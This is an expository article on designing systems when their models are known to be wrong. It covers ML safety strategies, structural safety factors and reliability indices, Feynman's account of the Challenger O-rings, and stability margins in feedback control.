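# Designing AI systems when the model is known to be wrong: safety margins, conservative control and monitoring

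## What it means to know that the model is wrong

Engineers use models to predict how a bridge, an aircraft or a piece of software will behave. A model may be a set of equations, a simulation or a trained neural network. Every model differs from the real system somewhere, and the designer usually doesn't know where or by how much. Since the nineteenth century, several branches of engineering have developed methods for building reasonably safe things anyway. Engineers add more strength than the calculation requires, look for designs that work under many models instead of one, watch for signs that the model no longer fits, and keep a simpler system ready to take over. Researchers have since applied many of these methods to systems that learn from data. The model the designer computes with is called the nominal model, and the difference between its predictions and the real system's behavior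 is the model error.

A personnel project at IBM is a small example of a sound calculation on a wrong model. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes an algorithm for predicting which IBM employees would resign in the next six months, based on past personnel and pay records. A few of the features that helped it predict resignations were the result of past takeovers, because employees of the companies IBM bought had contracts that obliged them to stay for a fixed time. The pattern was in the records, but it would not hold for the employees whose future IBM wanted to predict. The team noticed this only because it had insisted on a model that people could read, in this case a set of rules from a decision tree.

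### Kinds of uncertainty

Some errors in such a project would remain however many records were added, because two employees with identical files may still do different things. Statisticians call this random variation aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it in principle, though the evidence may be too expensive to gather. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) suggests plotting a learned component's accuracy against the amount of training data as a rough test. If the curve is still rising, part of the error is epistemic. The border between the two kinds depends on the equipment. A blurred shape far down the road is noise with a poor camera, and a better camera may resolve it, but no camera on the car can show what is around a corner.

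Within epistemic uncertainty, it matters whether the model contains a wrong number or lacks a part. If a bridge calculation may have the wrong figure for the strength of the steel, the engineer can state a range for that figure and repeat the calculation at both ends. But if the calculation leaves out metal fatigue, there is no figure to vary. Control engineers call behaviour that the model leaves out unmodelled dynamics, and it often involves people. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) mentions drivers who went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes, which a model of the brakes alone would miss. It also lists the standard reasons why structural engineers want spare strength. Two of these, heavier loads and weaker materials than foreseen, are matters of variation that a probability distribution can often describe. Hansson sees no easy probabilistic treatment for others on the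 list, which include imperfect theories of how a part fails, unknown failure mechanisms and human error.

The usual terms for that difference come from the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where one can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where one cannot. Hansson gives roulette as an example of risk and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty. He also counts situations in which people cannot even list the possible outcomes as uncertainty. In his view, almost every real decision involves uncertainty, and treating the probabilities as known is a simplification.

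Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. An imaginary ship in Hansson's paper brings out what the dispute is about. A shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable vessel, and an analysis of risks and benefits puts the cost of lifeboats above 1,000 million dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. A defender of probabilities can reach the same verdict by adding a term. Let *q* be the calculated probability of sinking, *p* the probability that the analysis is mistaken, and *r* the probability of sinking if it is. Then

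$$P(\text{sinking}) = (1-p)\,q + p\,r$$

If *q* is one in a billion and *p* and *r* are each one in a thousand (invented numbers), the total is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the second term. The two sides may agree on the lifeboats and still disagree on whether *p* and *r* are meaningful. There is no record of earlier unsinkable ships from which to estimate them, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the possibility that it is itself false. On either view, once the calculated risk is very small, further work on *q* hardly changes the answer.

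Policy analysts call a still worse position "deep uncertainty". *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term planning for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the conceptual models that relate the main driving forces to each other, the probability distributions for the variables and parameters in those models, and how to value the possible outcomes. The definition distinguishes a wrong model structure from an unknown value within the model. It also covers what people want, which measurement cannot settle, and it treats disagreement between the parties as sufficient for deep uncertainty even when each of them feels sure.

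Some uncertainties in climate policy are easier to assign probabilities to than others. Scientists might agree on a distribution for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, firmly enough to convince any reasonable party. Lempert and his co-authors expect no such agreement on the chance that new technology will make cutting emissions much cheaper. A policy tuned to the best guess may then fail the first time something unexpected happens. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, cites the systems analyst Edward Quade, who in 1989 ranked random variation "among the least of our worries" compared with uncertainty about the state of the world and about human behaviour.

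### Why a low average loss does not protect where data are absent

The standard way to train a predictor treats its task as one of risk in Knight's sense. Write *x* for the features of a case, *y* for the true outcome, *h* for the predictor and *L* for a loss function that measures how far a prediction lies from the truth. The quantity of interest is the expected loss over all cases the predictor might meet, $R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]$. Nobody has the distribution needed to compute it, so training minimises the average over *m* past examples instead:

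$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

If a region of possible inputs contains no training examples, the sum has no term from that region, and *h* gets the same score whether its answers there are sensible or absurd. Those answers depend on what statisticians call inductive bias, the way the chosen type of model extends patterns beyond its data. The IBM records contained an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, but no one else like them, so any prediction for that person came from the inductive bias.

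More data helps only to a limited extent, because the average converges to *R(h)* as *m* grows, and *R(h)* is itself an average. Suppose one kind of input appears once in 100,000 cases, the predictor gets every such input wrong, and each error has a loss of 1. These errors add 0.00001 to *R(h)*, whether the predictor is mislabelling holiday photographs or failing to detect pedestrians at night. An average is also less useful when there are few cases to average over. Varshney (2016) points out in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that if doctors use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its largest error matters more than its mean error.

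The convergence also requires that later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. A change in that distribution is called distribution shift. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for veterans or for a rural population. Training tends to reach a low overall error by accepting more errors on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common, and this rise can't be predicted from the original score.

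### Three models that can be wrong

When people say that "the model" in an AI system is wrong, they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

One model that can be wrong is the system's learned model of its environment. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses an automatic emergency brake as its running example. The brake's software estimates the position, outline and direction of motion of each surrounding car and cyclist, and uses these estimates to decide whether to override the driver. A missed cyclist or an imprecise position can cause an accident even if the decision rule is faultless. Such a model can also be right for the wrong reason. A classifier described in the National Academies study separated bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

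The stated objective is itself a model of what people want from the system. The loss function above compares a prediction with an outcome and does not account for who is harmed. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname is a strong indicator of religion and caste. Using the surname raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points, an improvement by the lender's measure, but made the decisions less fair. Better data would not have removed this conflict, because the fault was in the objective rather than the predictions. Rueß and Burton describe a related problem, that a specification for an open environment is incomplete because nobody can write down the desired behaviour for every set of conditions.

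The engineers also have their own model of how the system behaves. With conventional electronics, they could analyse how each component fails and trace the fault through the rest of the machine. For a large network, they rely on looser beliefs, such as that an input between two training examples will get an answer between the two known answers. The National Academies committee states that safety depends on assuming this kind of smoothness, and that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty providing it. Very small changes to the input, in some demonstrations to a single pixel, can change a network's output. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, states that the inner workings of today's complex models are opaque to users and that their predictions come without safety guarantees.

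Errors in the engineers' model of the system are probably the most troublesome, since engineers use that model to design the tests and safeguards. If they believe that the system's confidence falls when its input is unusual, they will build an alarm that triggers on low confidence, and the alarm will stay silent in the cases where that belief is false.

### Four families of protection

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argue that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty explains important aspects of these practices. For example, the possibility that the estimated probabilities are wrong can justify a second barrier behind one that almost never fails, which might otherwise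 seem wasteful. Varshney and Alemzadeh adopted this scheme, along with a definition of safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. They then looked for a counterpart to each family in machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship without hydrogen, for example, needs no device to prevent a hydrogen fire. For a learned predictor, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose using models that people can read and excluding features that have no causal connection to the outcome. They do not count an explanation produced afterwards for an opaque model, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. This approach may reduce accuracy on data like the training data. It also depends on someone recognising that a pattern is an accident of the data, as the IBM team did with the takeover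 contracts, so a hazard that looks like an ordinary feature will stay in the model.

Safety reserves are spare capacity, such as the safety factor of a bridge that can carry twice its expected load. Here the counterpart is mathematical. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, for example which distribution the cases will come from. Let *R(h, θ)* be the expected loss of predictor *h* under θ, and *R\*(θ)* the lowest loss that anyone could have reached who knew θ beforehand. Training then looks for the *h* that keeps one of these small:

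$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\theta \,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. A predictor chosen this way will usually do somewhat worse under the conditions the designer thought most likely. It is protected against every θ in the range the designer specified, but not against conditions outside that range, such as unmodelled dynamics, which can make it fail completely.

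Fuses and the dead man's handle on a train are safe-fail devices, which make a system stop working without causing harm. Classifiers have long had a similar mechanism called the reject option, in which the program gives no answer when its confidence is low and a person decides the case. This confidence can be misleading because programs commonly derive it from the distance between an input and the decision boundary, where the answer switches from one class to another. That distance is a reasonable measure where training examples are dense. Where there are none, inductive bias determines the boundary's position, so an input can be far from the boundary without good reason for confidence. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person examine every rare combination of features, whatever the confidence, as the IBM project did with the Australian employee. Human review takes time, so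 a machine that must act within milliseconds can only stop in an orderly way, which is not always safe.

Procedural safeguards are measures taken around the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh add software that guides inexperienced users in setting up training and evaluation. They also add open data, since a learned system's behaviour comes from its data as much as from its code. Surgical robots show why different kinds of safeguards have to work together. These robots have safe-fail mechanisms, but interrupted procedures and minor injuries are still reported, often resulting from a combination of a faulty instrument, an action of the surgeon and the patient's medical history. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite an analysis of 14 years of such reports to the US Food and Drug Administration as a way of learning which failures do harm and how surgical teams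 recover from them.

The paper adapts existing ideas and illustrates them with examples from its authors' own projects. It reports no experiment measuring how much safety each family of strategies adds, and it describes the strategies as far from fully developed.

### How engineering practice has to change

Nine years later the National Academies committee compared the 97.0% accuracy of a leading vision algorithm on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The algorithm's error rate is about thirty million times the baseline, though the comparison is rough because one figure is measured on photographs and the other is a requirement on a working system. The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone. Engineers have to reach the target by combining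 components that individually miss it, for example by adding radar and lidar for when the camera fails.

Knowing that the model is wrong first changes how designers specify it. In a learned component, training examples replace the written description of what a conventional component must do, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. The committee favours dividing the operational domain, the conditions under which the system may run, into a catalogue of scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. Designers then gather data to meet those targets, instead of assuming one fixed distribution and minimising the average error over it. A separate team should set its own data requirements for verification, so that the people who chose the training examples do not also choose the test data.

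Traditional safety engineering tries to remove as much uncertainty as it can, but a good deal remains with learned perception, so the rest of the machine must be designed to handle it. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, for example, its controller should slow the car as it approaches, which takes a little time but may give the camera a better view. To plan this way, the controller needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that 99% of the predictions to which a component assigns 99% probability must come true in use. But calibration depends on an assumed distribution for the conditions of use, so the probabilities may be wrong under distribution shift.

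The committee limited itself to physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and to what was known at the end of 2024. It did look at foundation models, very large networks that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, and judged that their performance fell short of safety standards. In his paper, Varshney separated consequential applications, where data are often unrepresentative and predictions few, from low-stakes applications with enormous data sets, and argued that only the consequential ones need much more than a low average loss. A foundation model used in a hospital doesn't fit this distinction, because it has both an enormous data set and serious consequences.

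Finally, systems in an open world will meet things no one catalogued, such as a new kind of vehicle or a new disease. The committee wants every learned component to have a novelty detector, along with a standing process for collecting data on what the detector finds and retraining on it. Building a detector involves a paradox, because once engineers have examples of a novel object they will usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer novel. They can hold some examples back and measure how many the detector catches, but the result applies to real use only if those examples resemble the novelties the system will later meet. The committee says no one can test this assumption before the system goes into service.

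## Safety factors and the probability of failure

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load the designer expects it to bear. A beam that breaks at 150 tonnes and is expected to carry 100 has a safety factor of 1.5. Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but they began expressing it as a number fairly recently. Hansson traces the term to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 mechanics textbook, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

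To use a safety factor, the designer picks one way the part could fail, estimates the highest load it will meet in service, multiplies that load by the factor, and makes the part strong enough for the result. Each way of failing needs its own calculation, because a bracket with plenty of reserve against bending out of shape may have little against fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads.

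Engineers mostly relied on experience to decide how large the safety factor should be. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) traces the factor of 1.5 for American military aircraft to 1930, when the Air Corps adopted it, at first only for loads on the tail. The Air Corps made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Engineers had noticed that aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely, but nobody could justify the figure statistically. Federal rules still apply it to the limit load, the highest load the designer plans for in service.

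This reserve has probably saved lives. In April 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over at 39,000 feet and lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. It was badly damaged, but it landed and nobody died. A large enough load can still exceed the reserve, as in 1966, when a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust far beyond its design limit. The reserve also adds weight, though less than one might guess. Modlin and Zipay cite a study of older aluminium aircraft in which lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saved 4% of the structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saved 10.5%.

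Toxicologists also use safety factors, but they divide by them instead of multiplying. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1954 that the acceptable daily intake of a food additive be calculated by dividing a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals by 100. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between animals and humans, times another ten for differences among humans. It is uncertain how much dividing by 100 lowers the risk, because the effects of very low doses are unknown.

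### From a factor to a probability

Likewise, a safety factor of 1.5 for a beam does not determine how often such beams will fail, because that also depends on how much their strength and loads vary. Structural engineers connected the safety factor to the probability of failure with a quantity called the reliability index, written β.

Let *R* be the strength of a beam and *S* the load on it. The beam fails when *R* − *S* is less than zero. If *R* and *S* vary independently and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), their difference is normal too. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The index counts how many standard deviations lie between the mean difference and the point of failure:

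$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

μ stands for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean strength is 150 with a standard deviation of 15, and the mean load is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, then the mean difference is 50, its standard deviation is √(225 + 100) ≈ 18.03, and β is 50/18.03 ≈ 2.77. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other two rows differs from it in one respect.

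| Case | Strength | Load | Factor on paper | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 150 ± 15 | 100 ± 10 | 1.5 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| Both spreads doubled | 150 ± 30 | 100 ± 20 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 8% |
| True mean strength 10% below the calculated 150 | 135 ± 15 | 100 ± 10 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.6% |

Doubling the spreads makes failure about thirty times as likely, which the index reflects but the unchanged safety factor does not. However, the index can still be wrong if the strength is overestimated, as in the last row. A designer unaware of the error will still calculate an index of 2.77 and report a 0.3% probability of failure, when the true probability is nine times higher.

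Real structures have many uncertain quantities, and few of them follow a bell curve. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes the usual method for handling this. Engineers rescale every quantity to a standard normal variable, then search the combinations of values at which the structure just fails for the one closest to the average. The distance from the average to that point is β. For the beam, the point is where strength and load both equal 115.4, which is the most likely way for it to fail.

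The search can settle on a failure point that is not the nearest one, or lose accuracy where the boundary between safe and failed is strongly curved. Vrouwenvelder warns that both errors may go unnoticed. JCSS's *Reliability*, from a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, limits the overestimate of β from such approximations to 5%. Even an error that small matters in the tail of the distribution. If the calculated β is 3.8, a 5% overestimate means the true probability of failure is about double the calculated one.

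### Partial factors

Few designers of ordinary buildings do these calculations themselves. The committees that write building codes do them and publish the results as partial factors, which divide the reserve among the separate sources of uncertainty. In the beam example, the mean strength of 150 is 1.30 times the strength at the most likely failure point, and the load at that point is 1.15 times the mean load. The product of these two factors is about 1.5, the ratio of mean strength to mean load. Strength gets the larger factor because it varies more.

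Codes apply the factors to characteristic values, which are already cautious: a strength that nearly all samples of the material exceed, or a load that the structure will seldom meet. With *G* for permanent loads such as the building's own weight, *Q* for variable loads such as people, snow and wind, and the subscript *k* for characteristic values, the basic check is

$$\frac{R_k}{\gamma_M} \;\ge\; \gamma_G\,G_k + \gamma_Q\,Q_k$$

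In *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, Formichi (2025) gives the standard European values as 1.35 for γ<sub>G</sub>, which applies to permanent loads, and 1.50 for γ<sub>Q</sub>, which applies to variable loads. He chairs the committee responsible for EN 1990, the standard on which the other European structural codes are based. With these values, a floor beam carrying a permanent load of 40 and a variable load of 30 must resist 1.35 × 40 + 1.50 × 30 = 99, before any allowance for the material, γ<sub>M</sub>. That allowance is small for steel. Taras (2021) lists γ<sub>M</sub> values between 1.0 and 1.1 for checks against yielding, the point where steel starts to deform permanently.

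Taras also lists the earlier single safety factors. Around 1930, engineers divided the breaking strength of steel by 3.0, and around 1950 they divided its yield strength by about 1.7. For an ordinary steel that yields at 235 megapascals, the earlier rule allowed a stress of about 140 megapascals and the later one allows 138. These limits are close despite the smaller factor because steel yields well before it breaks. To interpret a safety factor, a reader therefore needs to know which two quantities it compares.

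The European codes aim for a β of 3.8 over a 50-year design life, which corresponds to a failure probability of roughly 1 in 14,000. According to *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) that Formichi quotes, designs that follow the rules meet this target "on average". Individual structural members can be far from it. Each country may set some of the codes' values itself, and when the JRC checked the choices of 20 countries, reliability varied widely and in some cases fell below the target.

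The factors also depend partly on precedent. An optimisation described in the same 2024 report gave 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for the loads people and furniture place on floors, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The report advises caution about such a large change because the theory behind it is open to question, the existing factors have no bad record that calls for urgent change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of targets and load factors as still under way.

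The targets also depend on cost. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 for the most common design situation, and stricter targets where failure would do more harm or safety is cheap. It recommends a less strict target where loads or strengths are very uncertain, as in many earthquake calculations, because high reliability would cost too much there. The safety margin still grows with the uncertainty, but not by enough to keep the risk constant.

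### Should probabilities replace factors?

Some engineers wanted to drop the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, from 1961, argues that because strength and load both vary, their ratio has a distribution, and a single value of it has no engineering significance except to show where that distribution lies. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. In the beam example, the same factor of 1.5 corresponded to failure probabilities of 0.3% and 8%, which supports the argument. A designer who knows how much strength and load vary can put material where it most reduces the probability of failure.

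A safe structure's failure probability is hard to estimate because it depends on the tails of the distributions, where there are hardly any data. Hansson describes a problem known as distribution arbitrariness, in which tests on a material often cannot settle which of several curves describes its strength. The curves nearly agree in the middle but differ greatly at the ends. If the beam's strength and load follow slightly skewed lognormal distributions instead of normal ones with the same means and spreads, its failure probability changes only from 0.28% to 0.20%. But if the mean strength is raised to 200 with the same 10% spread, the normal curves give a failure probability of about 4 in a million, while the lognormal ones give less than 0.5 in a million. So the more reliable the structure, the more its calculated reliability depends on a choice of curve that the evidence does not settle.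 *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, a debate paper, points out that two equally justifiable probabilistic codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude, and argues that the profession should agree on one standard code.

Vrouwenvelder treats such probabilities as degrees of belief rather than observed frequencies, which lets an engineer include doubt about the model as another variable. If the error in the formula for the beam's strength has a standard deviation of 15, β falls from 2.77 to 2.13 and the failure probability rises to about 1.7%. This method works for doubts that someone has thought of. Vrouwenvelder also lists hazards that are known in principle but that engineers overlook or ignore, and hazards that no one could foresee. He admits that engineers still rely on other tools as well, such as quality assurance and designing structures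 to survive local damage.

Hansson thinks a safety factor protects better against causes of failure that nobody listed, since his reasons for wanting spare strength include mistakes in the theory and the design. Modlin and Zipay disagree in the case of aircraft. They say the factor of 1.5 covers loads above the limit, deflections under those loads and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed, but not errors in the analysis, which they assume is competent.

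Both positions have some merit. Spare strength helps whatever the reason for the shortfall, and the beam in the last row of the table will probably still stand. But its real factor is now 1.35, so less strength is left for an unexpected load. This is why Modlin and Zipay do not want anyone to plan on using the reserve for mistakes.

Spare strength also helps only if strength can resist the unlisted problem. *Factors of safety (2025)*, an essay by an engineer, calls the Tacoma Narrows bridge perhaps the most famous case of a previously unknown mode of failure. The bridge fell in 1940 after a moderate wind set its deck twisting. The twisting reinforced itself, so a reserve of strength against the wind's steady push did not protect the bridge.

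Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications it can't provide an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable for dangers that can't be given meaningful probabilities. That seems right, though a factor doesn't show how much it protects against such dangers. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, argue that a safety factor rule is a method for deciding on incomplete data, and that following it does not by itself make the decision right. The rule is appealing partly because it is simple and people often can't wait for better data.

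Neither approach covers gross human error, because EN 1990 makes no allowance for it and the JCSS targets apply to structures as designed, not as built. When the European codes were being introduced, Thorburn and MacArthur complained that the attention to partial factors disguised the real risk. They argued that adjusting a factor affects cost and everyday performance, but that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public.

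### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to form a seal. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials had used the term "safety factor" to justify the flight.

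On earlier flights, gas had eroded some O-rings and blown past others. When officials reviewed Challenger's launch, they considered flight 51-C, on which the deepest erosion was one-third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one radius. Officials divided that depth by the depth of the erosion and claimed a safety factor of three.

Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks one-third of the way through under the load it was built for. The design has failed and had no safety factor, let alone a factor of three, even though the bridge is still standing.

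A safety factor needs an expected demand and a known point of failure, and the O-rings had neither. The designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion showed that their model of the joint was wrong. Its depth varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody understood, which left no basis for naming a highest value. Nor was one radius a dependable failure point, since the escaping gas showed that a ring might fail without eroding through. (A developer who claims a safety margin for an AI model's capabilities needs the same two quantities.)

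NASA's mathematical model assumed that the depth of erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. The data points were scattered around the line, some twice as high and some half as high, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible. That alone would cut the supposed safety factor from three to one and a half. The strength of the gas stream was also unknown, because it depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty. Feynman had no great objection to making such a model, but he did object to believing its answer.

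### How success uses up a margin

Officials took the safe return of all the earlier flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable, but a run of successes is weak evidence of that. Shuttles had flown 24 missions before Challenger's last, and if each had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all 24 was still about 79%. Working engineers gave Feynman estimates of around 1 in 100 for the chance of disaster, while managers claimed 1 in 100,000. Of nearly 2,900 flights with other solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, a rate closer to the engineers' estimate.

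*Factors of safety* describes the temptation to lower a factor when designs keep working. Some people conclude that the factor is right, and others that it is too conservative and could come down a little. The second group is sometimes correct, and a code committee can weigh its case openly. But a factor can also shrink without anyone deciding to lower it, as happened with the shuttle's main engines.

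NASA adopted a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that, roughly, an engine could be certified for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failure. Replacing parts had made it impractical to test whole engines, so NASA first applied the rule to components instead. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest of them found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The FAA counts a crack as a failure, but NASA still set the limit for these blades at 1,375 seconds.

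When someone objected that the safety factor of 2 had been lost, the answer was that one turbine had run 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, and later tests found cracks at 1,150. A limit in the spirit of the original rule would have been half of 1,150, or 575 seconds, which is less than half the limit NASA set.

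The last step was to redefine failure as a completely broken blade. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and cracks became a matter for maintenance. Feynman accepted that this might be sound, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken off. But he doubted that anyone knew whether cracks always grow slowly enough for a blade to last the mission. He blamed the gradual loosening of the rules on launch schedules that left too little time for the engineering. Each change came with an apparently logical argument, and the changes continued until flights could go ahead on time.

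The shuttle's flight software did not have this problem. A separate group tested each release as an adversary of the programmers, and everyone treated any error it found as very serious, even though no flight had been in danger. But by the time Feynman wrote, managers were suggesting cuts to the tests because they thought them unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

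## Stability margins in feedback control

Extra strength makes a beam heavier and more expensive, but rarely less safe. But in machines that measure and correct their own behaviour, such as autopilots and thermostats, a correction can be too strong as well as too weak. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines feedback as any situation in which two or more connected systems influence each other. An early engineering example is the governor of a steam engine, in which two metal balls spin with the shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the throttle, which slows the engine down again.

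Feedback itself protects against a wrong model. The governor holds the speed roughly constant under different loads, so its builder does not need to predict the load. In *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) call model uncertainty a principal reason for using feedback. But feedback can also make a system unstable, so that disturbances grow until something breaks or reaches its limit instead of dying away. A stability margin measures how far the real machine can differ from the nominal model before a loop that is stable with that model becomes unstable.

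### Why late or over-strong corrections are dangerous

Suppose the water in a shower is 10 degrees too cold, and a controller adjusts the valve every few seconds to correct the temperature by *k* times the error it measures. If the measurement is up to date, each adjustment multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 0.8, the error goes from 10 degrees to 2 and then to 0.4. With *k* = 2.5, the controller overshoots, making the water 15 degrees too hot, then 22.5 degrees too cold, and the error keeps growing. Any *k* between 0 and 2 eventually brings the water to the right temperature.

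Now let the water take one step to travel from the valve to the sensor, so that the controller always acts on an old measurement. If *e<sub>n</sub>* is the error at step *n*, then

$$e_{n+1} = e_n - k\,e_{n-1}$$

With *k* = 1.2, which was safe without the delay, an error of 10 degrees becomes −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and then 19.1. The controller keeps correcting an error that has already changed sign, so it pushes in the wrong direction. The delay halves the range of safe values of *k*, to those below 1.

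A wrong model has the same effect as a wrong *k*. If the designer chooses 0.8 and the real valve is *m* times as powerful as the nominal one, the loop behaves as though *k* were 0.8*m*. The value of *m* at which the loop stops being stable, called the gain margin, is 2.5 without the delay and 1.25 with it.

### Gain margin, phase margin and peak sensitivity

Real machines respond gradually, so engineers study them one frequency at a time. If a sine wave goes into a linear system, a wave of the same frequency comes out, but its height has changed and it arrives later. The ratio of the output height to the input height is the gain. The lateness is the phase lag, which engineers measure in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. A fixed delay causes more lag at higher frequencies, because a faster wave completes more of its cycle during the delay.

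Let *L*(*jω*) be the complex number that describes how a wave of frequency *ω* changes on one trip around the loop, through the controller and the plant (the machine under control). The controller subtracts what it measures, so a wave that returns half a cycle late reinforces itself. If it also returns at full size, it continues indefinitely. *L*(*jω*) then equals −1, the value engineers call the critical point.

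The gain margin is the factor by which the real gain can differ from the nominal gain before the loop reaches that point. Some loops have a margin in each direction, because they also become unstable if the gain is too low. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can take at the nominal gain. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, illustrate both with the loop

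$$L(s) = \frac{25}{s^3 + 10s^2 + 10s + 10}$$

where *s* stands for *jω*. Its gain margin is 3.6 and its phase margin is 29.1 degrees, at a frequency of 1.78 radians per second. At that frequency 29.1 degrees correspond to a delay of about 0.29 seconds, so a slow computer or sensor that added this much would make the loop unstable.

American military aircraft must usually have a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of about 2) and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Lehtomaki and his co-authors quote the specification's reasons: errors in the mathematical model and its data, changes due to weather, manufacturing tolerances, ageing and wear, and maintenance mistakes. Structural engineers give similar reasons for wanting spare strength.

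Each margin assumes the other quantity is exactly right, which is a serious weakness because real machines differ from their models in gain and phase at once. In the example above, a gain 23% higher than nominal, combined with 23 degrees of extra lag, is enough to bring the loop to the edge of instability. An engineer who looked only at the two margins would have expected the loop to tolerate much more gain.

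Peak sensitivity covers both kinds of error together. The sensitivity function is

$$S(j\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + L(j\omega)}$$

and its size is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance. At a frequency where |*S*| is 0.1, feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and where |*S*| is 2, feedback doubles it. The largest value over all frequencies is the peak sensitivity, *M<sub>s</sub>*. Since |1 + *L*| is the distance between *L* and the critical point, 1/*M<sub>s</sub>* is the closest that the loop ever comes to it. That distance guarantees a minimum for each of the older margins:

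$$\text{gain margin} \ge \frac{M_s}{M_s - 1}, \qquad \text{phase margin} \ge 2\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1}{2M_s}\right)$$

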